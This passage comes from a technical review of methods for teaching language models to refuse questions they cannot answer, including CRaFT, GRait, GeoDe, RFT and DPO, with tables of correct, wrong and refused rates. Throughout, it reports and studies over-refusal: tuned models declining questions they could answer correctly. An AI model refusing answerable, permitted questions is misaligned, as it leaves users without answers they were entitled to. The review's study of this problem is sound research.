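Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers has the opposite problem of removing refusals the model should keep. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) studied models that, after such training, fill in a problem's missing conditions and answer confidently. They built SUM, a set of math problems that pairs answerable problems with unanswerable versions. Mixing some of the unanswerable ones into training should bring refusals back, but the concern is how much accuracy the model would lose on solvable problems.

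Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used SUM for this purpose in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*. They made 25% of their mathematics training problems unanswerable and also trained on TriviaQA questions and some long-form tasks. A correct short answer earned 1 point, a refusal 0.1 and a wrong answer 0, so answering had a higher expected score than refusing whenever the model had more than a 10% chance of being correct.

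They trained two versions of each model. In the first, the grader saw only the final answer on long-form tasks, and in the second it also checked a summary of the model's reasoning. The table lists them in that order. AIME is a hard American school mathematics contest whose problems are all solvable.

| Model | TriviaQA: correct / wrong / refused (%) | AIME 2024 correct | AIME 2025 correct | Unanswerable SUM problems refused |
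|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B, before | 36.5 / 61.5 / 2.0 | 49.2% | 39.2% | 40.6% |
| MiMo-7B, first version | 43.3 / 26.9 / 29.8 | 66.6% | 49.2% | 82.0% |
| MiMo-7B, second version | 45.9 / 27.9 / 26.2 | 65.0% | 52.5% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, before | 33.7 / 65.9 / 0.4 | 62.5% | 50.0% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, first version | 41.2 / 18.8 / 40.0 | 55.0% | 43.3% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, second version | 45.4 / 28.9 / 25.7 | 62.5% | 47.5% | 74.2% |

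On TriviaQA, all four trained models gave more correct answers than before, even though they refused at least a quarter of the questions. Refusal-aware tuning failed to produce this combination. However, the models had trained on other TriviaQA questions, so some of the gain may come from practice at that kind of question.

On the solvable mathematics problems, MiMo improved a great deal, while Qwen3 got worse in three of four comparisons and stayed level in the other. Wang and colleagues suspect the reason is that their data were of lower quality than the data Qwen3's developers had used. They conclude that teaching a model to refuse unanswerable questions doesn't hurt its other abilities, but they report no run without the unanswerable problems, so we can't tell from their table whether this is true. Liang and colleagues did make that comparison, and found that including unanswerable questions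 lowered the share of correct answers by about ten points. They used a smaller model, a slightly larger share of unanswerable questions and a different reward, so the size of the drop may depend heavily on the setup.

On SimpleQA, Qwen3-4B's wrong rate fell from 70.6% to 5.0% in the first version. Its correct rate fell from 2.7% to 0.7%, a loss of only two points but about three quarters of its correct answers.

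Wang and colleagues also found that MiMo's wrong rate on TriviaQA dropped steeply in roughly the first 40 training steps, while its correct rate rose noticeably only after the wrong rate had leveled off. MiMo learned to refuse faster than it learned to answer, so a short training run may show most of the refusals but few of the recovered correct answers.

### Refusal first, then answering

If models learn to refuse and to answer at different speeds, a trainer might teach the two separately. In *Know the Unknown*, Li, Tang and Yang (2024) designed a two-stage method for questions that come with a passage of text. A question is known if the passage contains the answer, and unknown if the passage is on a related subject but doesn't contain the answer.

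In the first stage, the model reads a question and a passage and replies only "Sufficient" or "Insufficient". This stage uses 1,292 training examples, half of each kind. The second stage uses 300 answerable questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining several facts. Li and colleagues then tested the model on 3,320 known and 3,320 unknown questions, instructing it to reply "Not Provided" if the passage was not sufficient.

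| Training | Llama-2-7B: known correct | Llama-2-7B: unknown refused | Mistral-7B: known correct | Mistral-7B: unknown refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3% | 58.3% | 85.1% | 63.0% |
| First stage only | 52.4% | 84.4% | 77.5% | 75.8% |
| First stage, then 300 ordinary answerable questions | 77.0% | 20.9% | 87.1% | 52.4% |
| First stage, then the full second stage | 79.7% | 93.0% | 87.3% | 75.3% |

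The first stage trained Llama-2 only to sort questions into two kinds, but this taught it to refuse, and its correct answers fell by 26.9 points. In this experiment, adding ordinary answerable questions to the training data restored nearly all of those answers, but refusals fell far below their original level.

Li and colleagues think the model could still identify unknown questions, because it sorted 66.7% of questions correctly on a separate test. They blame the HotpotQA prompts, which included the instruction to reply "Not Provided" even though every question had an answer. The instruction never affected the correct reply, so they think the model learned to ignore it.

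Their second stage therefore adds instructions that do affect the reply, such as a required tense, length or format. GPT-4 writes the target replies and checks them against all the instructions. The model has to read the instructions to match these targets, and it appears to carry this habit over to the refusal instruction. Each stage is less effective alone. Without the first stage, training on the same 300 questions with added instructions left Llama-2's refusal rate at 59.0%, about where it began.

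After training with the full method, Llama-2 answered 79.7% of known questions correctly, compared with 79.2% before, so its correct rate recovered completely. Its wrong answers to these questions fell from 8.5% to 1.4%, but its refusals rose from 12.2% to 18.9%. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 did not recover, as its correct rate on known questions fell from 94.2% to 84.7%, while its refusals of unknown questions rose from 57.4% to 79.9%.

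The task is also easier with a passage than from memory, because the model can check whether a date or name appears in the text. Li and colleagues tested their tuned Llama-2 on questions without passages and measured how well its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. It did better than the untuned model but much worse than R-Tuning on ParaRel, with an average precision of 54.7% compared with 69.5% for R-Tuning.

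### What the prompt contributes

When refusal depends on an instruction, the prompt is part of the method, as in *ConfRAG* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025). Its fine-tuning step, ConfQA, keeps the correct answer as the target when the model gets a question right and uses a statement of uncertainty only when the model gets it wrong. This is close to the original one-try labeling, but ConfQA trains on simple, single facts and adds to each question a "dampening prompt" that steers the model away from answers it isn't confident about.

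ConfQA also makes wrongful refusals less harmful. When the model expresses uncertainty, the system looks up documents and answers from them, so a wrongful refusal causes an unnecessary search but the user may still get the right answer.

Whether a model refuses can depend entirely on its prompt. Wang and colleagues trained a model on data in which half the prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When they tested it without the instruction, it refused none of the unanswerable questions. Not every method produces this dependence, since Cheng and colleagues' supervised model refused readily without being told to. Where refusals do depend on the instruction, a developer can turn them on and off without retraining, and any comparison of results should account for whether the prompt included the instruction.

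### Learning from the model's own correct answers

The training target for an answerable question can be either the reference answer or a correct reply from the model itself. *TruthRL* includes a baseline of each kind. In both, the researchers sampled 256 replies to each training question and relabeled the question only if none was correct. This rule is very lenient, since a question the model answers correctly in 1% of samples has a 92% chance of keeping its answer.

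The R-Tuning baseline then trained the model on reference answers. The other baseline, rejection sampling fine-tuning (RFT), trained the model on its own sampled replies, including their reasoning. Each reply either reached the correct answer or, for relabeled questions, ended in "I don't know". *TruthRL* compares them on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, and on three other datasets. The rates below are for questions asked without supporting documents.

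| Model and training | CRAG: correct / wrong / refused (%) | Average of four sets: correct / wrong / refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 30.6 / 48.1 / 21.3 | 22.7 / 61.4 / 15.9 |
| Reference answers, no refusals | 24.3 / 75.7 / 0.0 | 21.3 / 78.7 / 0.0 |
| R-Tuning | 14.5 / 21.9 / 63.6 | 9.8 / 11.3 / 78.9 |
| RFT | 29.9 / 46.7 / 23.4 | 23.8 / 48.4 / 27.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 40.1 / 44.5 / 15.4 | 32.1 / 53.1 / 14.8 |
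| Reference answers, no refusals | 28.9 / 71.1 / 0.0 | 24.8 / 75.2 / 0.0 |
| R-Tuning | 25.8 / 39.5 / 34.7 | 19.9 / 33.5 / 46.6 |
| RFT | 40.4 / 48.1 / 11.5 | 31.7 / 56.8 / 11.5 |

On CRAG, Qwen2.5-7B gives about twice as many correct answers after RFT as after R-Tuning, but also more than twice as many wrong ones. RFT recovers the lost answers mainly by changing the model very little. The rates of correct and wrong answers are both within about two points of the original model's. This is unsurprising, since RFT trains the model to repeat what it already says.

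RFT looks better when averaged over the four sets. Qwen2.5-7B's wrong rate fell by 13 points and its correct rate rose slightly, so almost all of its new refusals replaced wrong answers. Llama-3.1-8B, however, refused less and answered wrongly more often than before training.

The rows without refusals help explain R-Tuning's losses. Training on reference answers alone lowered the share of correct answers on CRAG by 6.3 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 11.2 points for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's drop is most of the 14.3 points it lost with R-Tuning. One likely reason is that the reference answers contain no reasoning, so the model learns to reply directly to questions it used to answer with step-by-step reasoning. This loss isn't inevitable, since Gao and colleagues saw none when they tuned the same Llama model on unmodified answers.

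The comparison also changes when the model receives documents along with the question. Averaged over the four sets, Qwen2.5-7B does better after RFT (41.1% correct and 30.2% wrong) than after R-Tuning (37.7% and 35.6%), while Llama-3.1-8B does better after R-Tuning (40.1% and 48.8%) than after RFT (37.7% and 53.5%).

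## Does choosing the "I don't know" labels more carefully restore lost answers?

Adding or dropping training questions changes the mix of examples but not how each one is labeled. In the original method, each label is based on a single answer from the model. If bad labels cause the model to refuse questions it can answer, better labels should restore correct answers without a comparable rise in wrong ones. Researchers have tried sampling several answers per question, discarding questions with doubtful labels, weighting the examples, and basing the labels on the model's internal state.

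### Asking each question ten times

Yang and colleagues switched to repeated sampling in 2023. They took 8,000 TriviaQA questions, half of which Llama-2-13B-chat answered correctly under greedy decoding, and sampled ten more replies to each. In their simplest variant, Absolute, a question counts as known if at least one of the ten replies is correct. The model is then trained to give one of its own correct replies to each known question and a fixed apology to every other question. About a quarter of the training questions had answers the model was unlikely to know, so the data contained roughly three answers for each refusal.

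Two more variants use the same labels but add a statement of confidence before each kept answer, either as a percentage or in words, such as "I'm fairly confident that". The last variant, Multisample, is the scheme without a threshold described earlier. It uses all ten replies as training examples and replaces the wrong ones with refusals.

The table gives results on 9,960 TriviaQA test questions. The third column is the over-conservativeness score. The last column shows how many questions the model now refuses, out of those it got wrong before tuning and still doesn't answer correctly.

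| Training | Accuracy | Refused, of those correct before | Refused, of those still not correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Prompt only | 64.7% | 12.5% | 33.8% |
| Absolute | 71.3% | 9.9% | 47.7% |
| Confidence as a percentage | 69.8% | 12.4% | 61.1% |
| Confidence in words | 73.3% | 10.7% | 58.9% |
| Multisample | 68.9% | 15.9% | 67.7% |

The drop in accuracy reflects only part of the loss. Absolute's accuracy is only 2.4 points below the untuned model's, but it refuses 9.9% of the questions that the untuned model got right, or 7.3% of all questions. Part of the gap between 2.4 and 7.3 points comes from questions that Absolute answers correctly and the untuned model got wrong. Part may come from the grading, which counts a reply as accurate if it contains the right answer, even alongside an apology.

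Part of the difference between the variants comes from how often the model must get a question right before training favors answering it. A question will probably pass the one-in-ten rule if the model gets it right more than about 7% of the time. Under Multisample, most of a question's targets are answers only if the model is right more than half the time. A model that learns the most common target would therefore refuse far more under Multisample, as it did. When Yang and colleagues raised the threshold within Absolute, the model also refused more of the questions it knew and more of those it didn't.

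Training the model to state its confidence in words uses the same labels as Absolute but gave better results. Yang and colleagues compared the two methods on 1,000 easy questions that the model had written and answered correctly itself. The model refused 3.6% of them when trained to state its confidence in words and 8.0% when trained with Absolute. They also asked who had written each of 1,000 scientific papers published in 2023, which the model had no way of knowing. Here the refusal rates were 79.9% and 34.2%. If the model had only become more or less willing to refuse, both rates would have moved in the same direction, so the richer training targets seem to have helped it tell the two kinds of question apart. The paper makes this comparison for only one model.

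Adding multiple-choice questions to the training data made the Multisample model refuse many more questions it could answer. After tuning on TriviaQA alone, it refused 4.2% of the MMLU questions it used to get right. When Yang and colleagues added 284 MMLU questions to the 8,000 from TriviaQA, that share rose to 44.6%, and accuracy fell from 49.9% to 33.7%. The untuned model gets just under half of MMLU right, so refusal was probably the most common training target for many of the added questions. For the model tuned to state its confidence in words, the same addition raised wrongful refusals only from 1.0% to 5.3%.

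### Two kinds of conflicting label

Repeated sampling fixes most labels far from the cutoff, but labels near the cutoff still depend on chance. Zhu and colleagues designed CRaFT (Certainty Represented Knowledge Flow for Refusal-Aware Instruction Tuning) to remove the doubtful examples. They attribute wrongful refusals to two conflicts between the labels and the model. In a static conflict, the model represents two questions similarly, but they have opposite labels. In a dynamic conflict, the model becomes able to answer a question during tuning, but the question is still labeled "I don't know".

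To measure static conflict, they take the hidden state of each question, which is the list of numbers that the model's last layer computes for it. They compare hidden states by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. For every relabeled question they find the most similar question that kept its answer, and then calculate

conflict rate = (relabeled questions whose closest match exceeds a similarity cutoff) ÷ (all relabeled questions).

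With a cutoff of 0.97, conflict rates were substantial across several models and datasets. The measure has a weakness, since a larger set of kept questions makes a close match more likely, whatever the quality of the labels. A conflict also isn't always a mistake. A model may represent questions about the capitals of France and Palau almost identically but know only the first answer. The opposite labels are then correct, and removing the pair takes away an example of the distinction the model needs to learn.

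Zhu and colleagues argue that static conflicts arise because a small change in the hidden state can suddenly change correctness, whereas certainty changes smoothly. Their derivation doesn't establish this difference, because on multiple-choice questions they define correctness as the probability of the right option, which also changes smoothly with the hidden state and whose gradient they write out. The sudden change comes from the threshold that turns this probability into a label.

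### How CRaFT chooses its examples

CRaFT starts by measuring the model's correctness and certainty on each training question. For multiple-choice questions, correctness is the probability that the model gives to the right letter, and certainty is

p(A) log p(A) + p(B) log p(B) + p(C) log p(C) + p(D) log p(D).

This is 0 when all the probability is on one option and about −1.39 when the model spreads it evenly. The formula as printed has an extra minus sign, which contradicts the stated range. For open questions, the model generates ten replies. Correctness is the share that match the reference answer, and certainty is the average similarity between pairs of replies, measured with a separate model that turns sentences into lists of numbers.

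Next comes rehearsal training. Zhu and colleagues fine-tune a copy of the model on 1,000 questions that it already answers correctly and confidently, with no refusals among them. They then measure correctness again, and treat the change as a forecast of how the model's knowledge will shift during the real tuning. The selection has four steps:

1. Questions at or above a correctness threshold become candidates for keeping their answers.
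2. Questions below the threshold become candidates for "I don't know" only if their correctness fell during rehearsal. CRaFT discards the rest.
3. CRaFT keeps the most certain questions from the first group and the least certain from the second.
4. The original model, not the rehearsed copy, is then fine-tuned on the selected examples.

Anyone reusing the method should check the second step. If a model got all ten of its replies to an open question wrong, it can't do worse after rehearsal, so the rule as written would discard every question that the model never answers correctly and relabel only questions that it sometimes gets right. In one of the paper's captions, the discarded questions are instead those that the model answered correctly more often after rehearsal, which would avoid the problem.

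In its third step, CRaFT relabels the least certain questions, so it tends to leave out those that the model confidently gets wrong. The tuned model therefore sees few examples of refusing such questions, even though users are least likely to notice these errors.

In the experiments, both CRaFT and the basic refusal-aware tuning it was compared with used training data with one kept answer for every four refusals. According to the earlier idealized calculation, this mix makes the model very cautious. CRaFT changes which questions go into each group but was meant to keep this ratio the same.

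### Fewer errors, but more refusals

Zhu and colleagues trained on 5,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and 10,000 open-ended questions from TriviaQA. They used ARC-Challenge and Natural Questions to test whether the behavior carries over to other datasets. Each table cell gives the correct, wrong and refused rates in percent. "Certainty only" means CRaFT without the rehearsal step.

| Model and test | Untuned | Basic tuning | Certainty only | CRaFT |
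|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, MMLU | 45.6 / 52.8 / 1.6 | 44.5 / 39.6 / 15.9 | 39.7 / 31.0 / 29.3 | 43.9 / 36.4 / 19.7 |
| Llama-2-7B, ARC-Challenge | 53.9 / 46.0 / 0.1 | 55.8 / 38.1 / 6.1 | 51.4 / 32.3 / 16.3 | 54.7 / 35.9 / 9.4 |
| Llama-2-7B, TriviaQA | 54.0 / 46.0 / 0.0 | 41.3 / 18.3 / 40.4 | 45.2 / 20.5 / 34.3 | 38.5 / 12.9 / 48.6 |
| Llama-2-7B, Natural Questions | 29.3 / 70.7 / 0.0 | 16.2 / 27.6 / 56.2 | 21.2 / 38.8 / 40.0 | 15.8 / 22.4 / 61.8 |
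| Llama-3-8B, MMLU | 66.8 / 33.1 / 0.1 | 63.9 / 21.6 / 14.5 | 57.5 / 15.3 / 27.2 | 53.3 / 9.6 / 37.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, ARC-Challenge | 80.6 / 19.5 / 0.0 | 79.4 / 16.2 / 4.4 | 75.8 / 14.9 / 9.3 | 74.1 / 12.7 / 13.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | 66.8 / 33.2 / 0.0 | 45.4 / 13.2 / 41.4 | 49.1 / 18.0 / 32.9 | 43.5 / 10.9 / 45.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, Natural Questions | 40.3 / 59.7 / 0.0 | 17.2 / 25.6 / 57.2 | 22.3 / 41.6 / 36.1 | 19.0 / 27.5 / 53.5 |

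Zhu and colleagues conclude that CRaFT reduces over-refusal, but in seven of the eight comparisons it refused more than basic tuning and gave fewer correct answers. Their conclusion is based on a summary score that also gives credit for removing errors, which CRaFT did in seven of the eight comparisons.

CRaFT doesn't restore lost answers for either Llama-2 or Llama-3. The most extreme case is Llama-3 on MMLU, where CRaFT refused 22.6 points more than basic tuning, removing 12.0 points of wrong answers but also 10.6 points of correct ones. On ARC-Challenge, the same model lost more correct answers (5.3 points) than wrong ones (3.5). Llama-2 did better, losing 0.6 points of correct answers on MMLU while removing 3.2 points of wrong ones, and losing 0.4 on Natural Questions while removing 5.2. A reader who mainly wants fewer errors could reasonably prefer CRaFT for Llama-2.

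The certainty filter alone restored some lost answers on open questions. On TriviaQA, Llama-2 gained 3.9 points of correct answers and 2.2 of wrong ones over basic tuning, and Llama-3 gained 3.7 and 4.8. Wrong answers increased more on Natural Questions, where Llama-2 gained 5.0 points of correct answers and 11.2 of wrong ones, and Llama-3 gained 5.1 and 16.0. On the multiple-choice tests, the same filter reduced correct answers by between 3.6 and 6.4 points.

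Adding rehearsal to the certainty filter increased refusals in six of the eight comparisons, although rehearsal was meant to prevent wrongful refusals by keeping newly answerable questions out of the "I don't know" set. Refusals fell only in Llama-2's multiple-choice results. CRaFT also gave fewer correct answers than basic tuning at every rehearsal size Zhu and colleagues tested, from 200 to 1,629 questions for Llama-3 on MMLU and from 200 to 8,000 for Llama-2 on TriviaQA.

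The evidence for dynamic conflict is also weaker than it first appears. Llama-3 gave the right option a probability below 50% on 5,175 MMLU questions, and rehearsal raised that probability on 3,571 of them, or 69%. But this count includes rises of any size, so it doesn't show that the model learned to answer those questions. Among the other 8,867 questions, the probability rose on only 13%. The same pattern could appear if rehearsal made the model less sure of all its choices, which would raise low probabilities and lower high ones.

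On TriviaQA, correctness rose on about 12% of the questions where it had been below one half. Some of these increases are probably sampling noise. If the model's chance of answering a question correctly stays at 20%, a second set of ten replies will contain more correct ones than the first nearly 40% of the time.

The mix of refusals and answers that Llama-3 trained on in the MMLU experiment is also uncertain. By these counts, rehearsal left at most 1,604 questions to relabel if the threshold was one half, but a training set of 5,000 with four refusals per answer needs 4,000 refusals.

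### Choosing examples by their effect on the model

In *GRait*, which has the same lead author as CRaFT, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tried to select examples by how training on them would change the model. They used gradients, which describe how a small change to each model parameter would change the model's loss on an example. The loss is lower when the model gives the target reply more probability.

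Suppose that g is the gradient on a training example, h is the gradient on a test example, and the training step has size η. One step on the training example changes the test loss by about

−η (g · h),

where the dot product g · h is large when the two gradients point the same way. If it is positive, learning the first example also helps with the second.

GRait first splits the questions by correctness, with a threshold of one half, and relabels those below it. It then calculates two numbers for each relabeled example:

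refusal influence = g · (average gradient for refusing unknown questions)

stable influence = g · (average gradient for refusing unknown questions − average gradient for refusing known questions)

A high refusal influence means that the example is good at teaching the model to refuse other unknown questions, and GRait keeps the highest-scoring examples. Stable influence subtracts the example's effect on refusing known questions, which is the side effect that the trainer wants to avoid. GRait uses it to weight the selected examples, giving each one the weight

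e^(s/T) ÷ (average of e^(s/T) over the selected relabeled examples),

where s is the stable influence and T is a constant, set to 0.05. With two examples whose stable influences are 0.05 and 0, the weights come to 1.46 and 0.54, so the first counts nearly three times as much.

The theory behind the weights is shaky because two of its assumptions can't both hold exactly. The first is that when training makes refusing a known question more likely, the loss on answering that question rises by the same amount, so the gradients for answering and for refusing should point in opposite directions. The second is that these gradients are nearly at right angles on average, which an experiment with Llama-2 on MMLU supports. The weights may still work in practice, and the results are a better test of them.

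The table compares GRait with basic tuning and with a version that selects examples by refusal influence but weights them equally. Each method used four refusal examples for every answer example in training, and each cell again gives correct, wrong and refused rates in percent.

| Model and test | Basic tuning | GRait, equal weights | GRait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, MMLU | 44.5 / 39.6 / 15.9 | 42.8 / 26.5 / 30.7 | 43.5 / 27.1 / 29.4 |
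| Llama-2-7B, ARC-Challenge | 55.8 / 38.1 / 6.1 | 54.1 / 26.7 / 19.2 | 55.2 / 26.5 / 18.3 |
| Llama-2-7B, TriviaQA | 52.2 / 35.9 / 11.9 | 41.9 / 18.1 / 40.0 | 43.6 / 18.4 / 38.0 |
| Llama-2-7B, Natural Questions | 22.6 / 60.9 / 16.5 | 20.1 / 48.3 / 31.6 | 20.8 / 49.7 / 29.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, MMLU | 63.9 / 21.6 / 14.5 | 49.6 / 7.0 / 43.4 | 50.4 / 6.9 / 42.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, ARC-Challenge | 79.4 / 16.2 / 4.4 | 69.1 / 8.6 / 22.3 | 70.2 / 8.7 / 21.1 |
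| Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | 56.6 / 28.3 / 15.1 | 54.3 / 18.3 / 27.4 | 55.3 / 18.3 / 26.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, Natural Questions | 25.1 / 74.9 / 0.0 | 21.6 / 39.1 / 39.3 | 21.9 / 38.8 / 39.3 |

GRait gave fewer correct answers than basic tuning in all eight comparisons, though it often removed far more wrong answers than correct ones. For Llama-2 on MMLU, wrong answers fell by 12.5 points and correct ones by only 1.0. For Llama-3 on TriviaQA, they fell by 10.0 and 1.3 points. Llama-3 again lost far more correct answers on the multiple-choice tests, including 13.5 points on MMLU, where wrong answers fell by 14.7.

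The weights restored answers, but very few. Compared with equal weights, they raised the correct rate in every row, by 0.3 to 1.7 points, while wrong answers rose by only 0.2 points on average. This is close to what better labels are supposed to do, which is to restore answers without adding wrong ones. One point on the MMLU test is about 15 questions, so the gains are small enough that repeated runs might not reproduce all of them.

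The training method mattered more than the weights. CRaFT's open-question experiments updated all the model's parameters, whereas Zhu and colleagues used LoRA in *GRait*, training only a small set of added parameters. With LoRA, basic tuning of Llama-3 on TriviaQA gave 56.6% correct and 28.3% wrong answers, compared with 45.4% and 13.2% in the CRaFT paper. On Natural Questions, the refusal rate was zero, compared with 57.2% in the CRaFT paper. Both papers sorted questions by correctness and used the same ratio of answers to refusals, so much of what looks like a labeling effect can depend on how the model is tuned.

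The choice of which answers to keep also had a large effect. GRait normally keeps the questions the model answers most reliably. For Llama-3, the researchers also tried keeping random known questions or the least reliable ones instead.

| Known questions kept | MMLU: correct / wrong / refused (%) | ARC-Challenge: correct / wrong / refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Most reliable | 50.4 / 6.9 / 42.7 | 70.2 / 8.7 / 21.1 |
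| Random | 61.4 / 20.5 / 18.1 | 78.7 / 15.6 / 5.7 |
| Least reliable | 64.0 / 25.3 / 10.7 | 79.7 / 19.0 / 1.3 |

Switching from the most reliable to the least reliable questions raised correct answers on MMLU by 13.6 points and wrong answers by 18.4 points. A model that only sees answers to questions it is nearly certain about learns to answer only those. Examples that are barely known teach it to try when it is less sure. The researchers point out that the most reliable examples give the cleanest training signal, but these examples also make the model more cautious.

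There may be a limit to how well any selection of examples can teach the model to refuse unknown questions without also teaching it to refuse known ones. On MMLU, the researchers measured how much each relabeled example taught the model to do each, and the correlation between the two was 0.886. The examples that best prevent errors are thus largely the same ones that cause wrongful refusals, and the researchers conclude that this kind of tuning can reduce over-refusal but not eliminate it.

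### Reading the label from the model's internal state

Every method so far decides what the model knows by checking its replies. GeoDe, the method in *Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026), instead uses a probe, which is a small classifier trained on a model's hidden states.

They first had the model answer 10,000 TriviaQA questions and marked each reply right or wrong. They then trained a probe to predict the mark from the hidden state x, using logistic regression. The probe learns a list of weights w and a constant b, and predicts that the model knows the answer if w · x + b is positive. The boundary between known and unknown is where this expression equals zero, and a question's distance from it is

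|w · x + b| ÷ (length of w).

GeoDe calculates this distance for the remaining TriviaQA training questions, about 77,600, and keeps the quarter farthest from the boundary. It labels questions on the known side with their reference answers and those on the unknown side with "I don't know". One version of GeoDe reads the model's hidden state at the end of the question, and the other at the end of the model's reply.

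This approach deals with static conflict directly, because the probe gives similar hidden states similar scores. It also replaces chance errors in the labels with the probe's errors. If the probe puts a question the model can answer on the unknown side, the model is trained to refuse it. The probe makes such errors less often far from the boundary. When An and colleagues split the questions into ten groups by distance from the boundary, the probe did little better than chance in the nearest group and steadily better in the farther ones.

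Most of the results for GeoDe are F1 scores, which combine two rates. The answer score combines the share of known questions that the model still answers correctly with the share of its answers that are correct. The refusal score does the same for refusals of unknown questions. On TriviaQA, with the probe applied to the question, GeoDe raised Llama-3-8B's answer score from 77.3 under basic tuning to 80.9, and its refusal score from 71.6 to 73.7. A rise in both suggests that the model got better at separating known from unknown questions, although the rates of correct and wrong answers can't be read from these scores.

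The gain carried over to Natural Questions, where the answer score rose from 47.0 to 54.0. However, the untuned model scored 61.4 when prompted to admit ignorance. The tuned model was better at refusing unknown questions (78.4 against 56.3) but still worse at answering known ones.

The paper gives correct and wrong rates only for a test in which the model receives passages along with the question. In one setting, the model gets a passage that contains the answer. In the other, it also gets a related passage without the answer, which can mislead it. A question counts as unknown here if the model fails to answer it even with the passage that contains the answer. Each cell gives correct, wrong and refused rates in percent.

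| Training | Right passage | Right and misleading passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 / 28.8 / 0.0 | 63.8 / 36.2 / 0.0 |
| Prompt only | 58.1 / 17.9 / 24.0 | 52.7 / 23.6 / 23.7 |
| Basic tuning | 61.0 / 11.8 / 27.2 | 50.4 / 15.3 / 34.3 |
| Probe on the question, all data | 67.3 / 13.0 / 19.7 | 63.3 / 16.8 / 19.9 |
| Probe on the question, farthest quarter | 51.5 / 9.2 / 39.3 | 49.1 / 11.4 / 39.5 |
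| Probe on the reply, all data | 54.8 / 11.9 / 33.3 | 50.0 / 15.7 / 34.3 |
| Probe on the reply, farthest quarter | 55.8 / 9.2 / 35.0 | 53.4 / 13.0 / 33.6 |

The probe that reads the question produced the best recovery of lost answers of any labeling method covered here, but only without GeoDe's distance filter. With the misleading passage present, it raised the correct-answer rate by 12.9 points over basic tuning and the wrong-answer rate by 1.5 points. Its correct rate was within half a point of the untuned model's, and its wrong rate was less than half the untuned model's. Adding the filter lowered the correct rate by 14.2 points and the wrong rate by 5.4 points.

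When the probe read the reply, the pattern reversed. Probe labels alone recovered no lost answers, and adding the filter improved both rates slightly. This inconsistency makes it hard to say that either the probe labels or the filter helps in general. The models had also been tuned on questions without passages, so the test measures how the behavior transfers to a different task. An and colleagues prefer the filtered versions because those score higher on a measure that combines the answer and refusal scores.

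The filter has to keep enough data to work. On TriviaQA with Qwen3-8B, keeping the farthest quarter gave an answer score of 77.7, while keeping only the farthest sixteenth gave 66.9. An and colleagues attribute the drop to too little training data. Keeping three quarters gave 75.8, the same as basic tuning.

GeoDe was also compared with a much simpler filter, which samples ten replies to a question and keeps the question only if all ten are right or all ten are wrong. With Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, this filter raised the refusal score from 74.3 to 77.0 but left the answer score almost unchanged, at 75.5. The cleaner labels made the model refuse more accurately but did not recover answers to questions it knew.

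In another experiment, An and colleagues fixed the training set at 20,000 questions and varied the share that kept their answers. Correct and wrong answers both rose with that share. GeoDe's filter picks the quarter of questions farthest from the boundary without fixing how many come from each side, so its results could partly reflect the mix of answers and "I don't know" labels. An and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of tuning still risks over-refusal and call the tradeoff an open challenge.

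### Why fixed labels fall behind

Training on labels from one dataset may not teach a model which questions it can answer in another. In the *GRait* experiments, Llama-3 was trained on TriviaQA questions, and its rate of correct answers fell 11.5 points on TriviaQA and 18.4 on Natural Questions compared with the untuned model. Yang and colleagues found that their supervised variants generalized to new question sets, but *Rejection Improves Reliability* (2024) reports that supervised tuning for honesty often generalized poorly in its experiments.

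The labels are also based on the model's accuracy before tuning. Suppose the model gets a question right 40% of the time, so the trainer labels it "I don't know." After the first of three passes through the data, the other examples may have raised the model's accuracy on that question to 70%. The remaining two passes will still push the model to refuse, because the training loss measures only how closely its reply matches the label, not whether it could now answer correctly.

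None of these methods fully accounts for how the model changes during tuning. CRaFT comes closest by rehearsing the tuning first, but it rehearses on answers alone, while the real tuning data contain four refusals for every answer, so the two runs could easily change the model in different ways. GRait calculates its gradients once, and its paper lists this static view of training as a limitation. GeoDe trains its probe on the original model's hidden states, which change during tuning.

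A trainer could relabel the questions after each pass, but this takes a lot of compute. Sampling ten replies to each of TriviaQA's 87,622 training questions produces about 876,000 replies per round. Measurement also becomes harder as training proceeds, because a model that has started to refuse gives no answer to grade, so the trainer has to get it to attempt the question first. CRaFT and GRait both put worked examples in the prompt when measuring correctness, and according to the GRait paper, one purpose is to stop chat models from declining or giving vague replies. Reinforcement learning can instead test the questions during training, but it has the same problem when every sampled reply is a refusal.

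## Do preference pairs that rank correct answers above "I don't know" work?

Supervised tuning gives the model a reply to copy for each question. That reply may be an answer or a refusal, but the data never mark a refusal as a bad reply. With preference pairs, a trainer can give two replies to the same question, a correct answer and "I don't know", and mark the refusal as worse.

### How direct preference optimization works

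The usual way to train on such pairs is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. The trainer keeps a frozen copy of the starting model as a reference. Let w be the preferred reply to a question x and l the rejected one. Let π(w|x) be the probability that the model in training gives to w, and π_ref(w|x) the probability that the reference gives to it. The method compares how much each reply has gained since training began:

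m = log(π(w|x) ÷ π_ref(w|x)) − log(π(l|x) ÷ π_ref(l|x))

The loss for the pair is

−log σ(βm), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)).

The two models are identical at the start, so m is 0 and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls as the preferred reply becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, and the constant β sets how quickly. Cheng and colleagues set β to 0.1. At that value, a tenfold increase in the preferred reply's likelihood relative to the rejected one's lowers the loss only to 0.58, so training keeps increasing the ratio to far more than ten times its starting value.

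The loss depends only on the difference between the two replies, so the model can reduce it by making w more likely or l less likely, and w doesn't have to become likely. This weakness shows up in several of the experiments below.

### Why the model has to tell the questions apart

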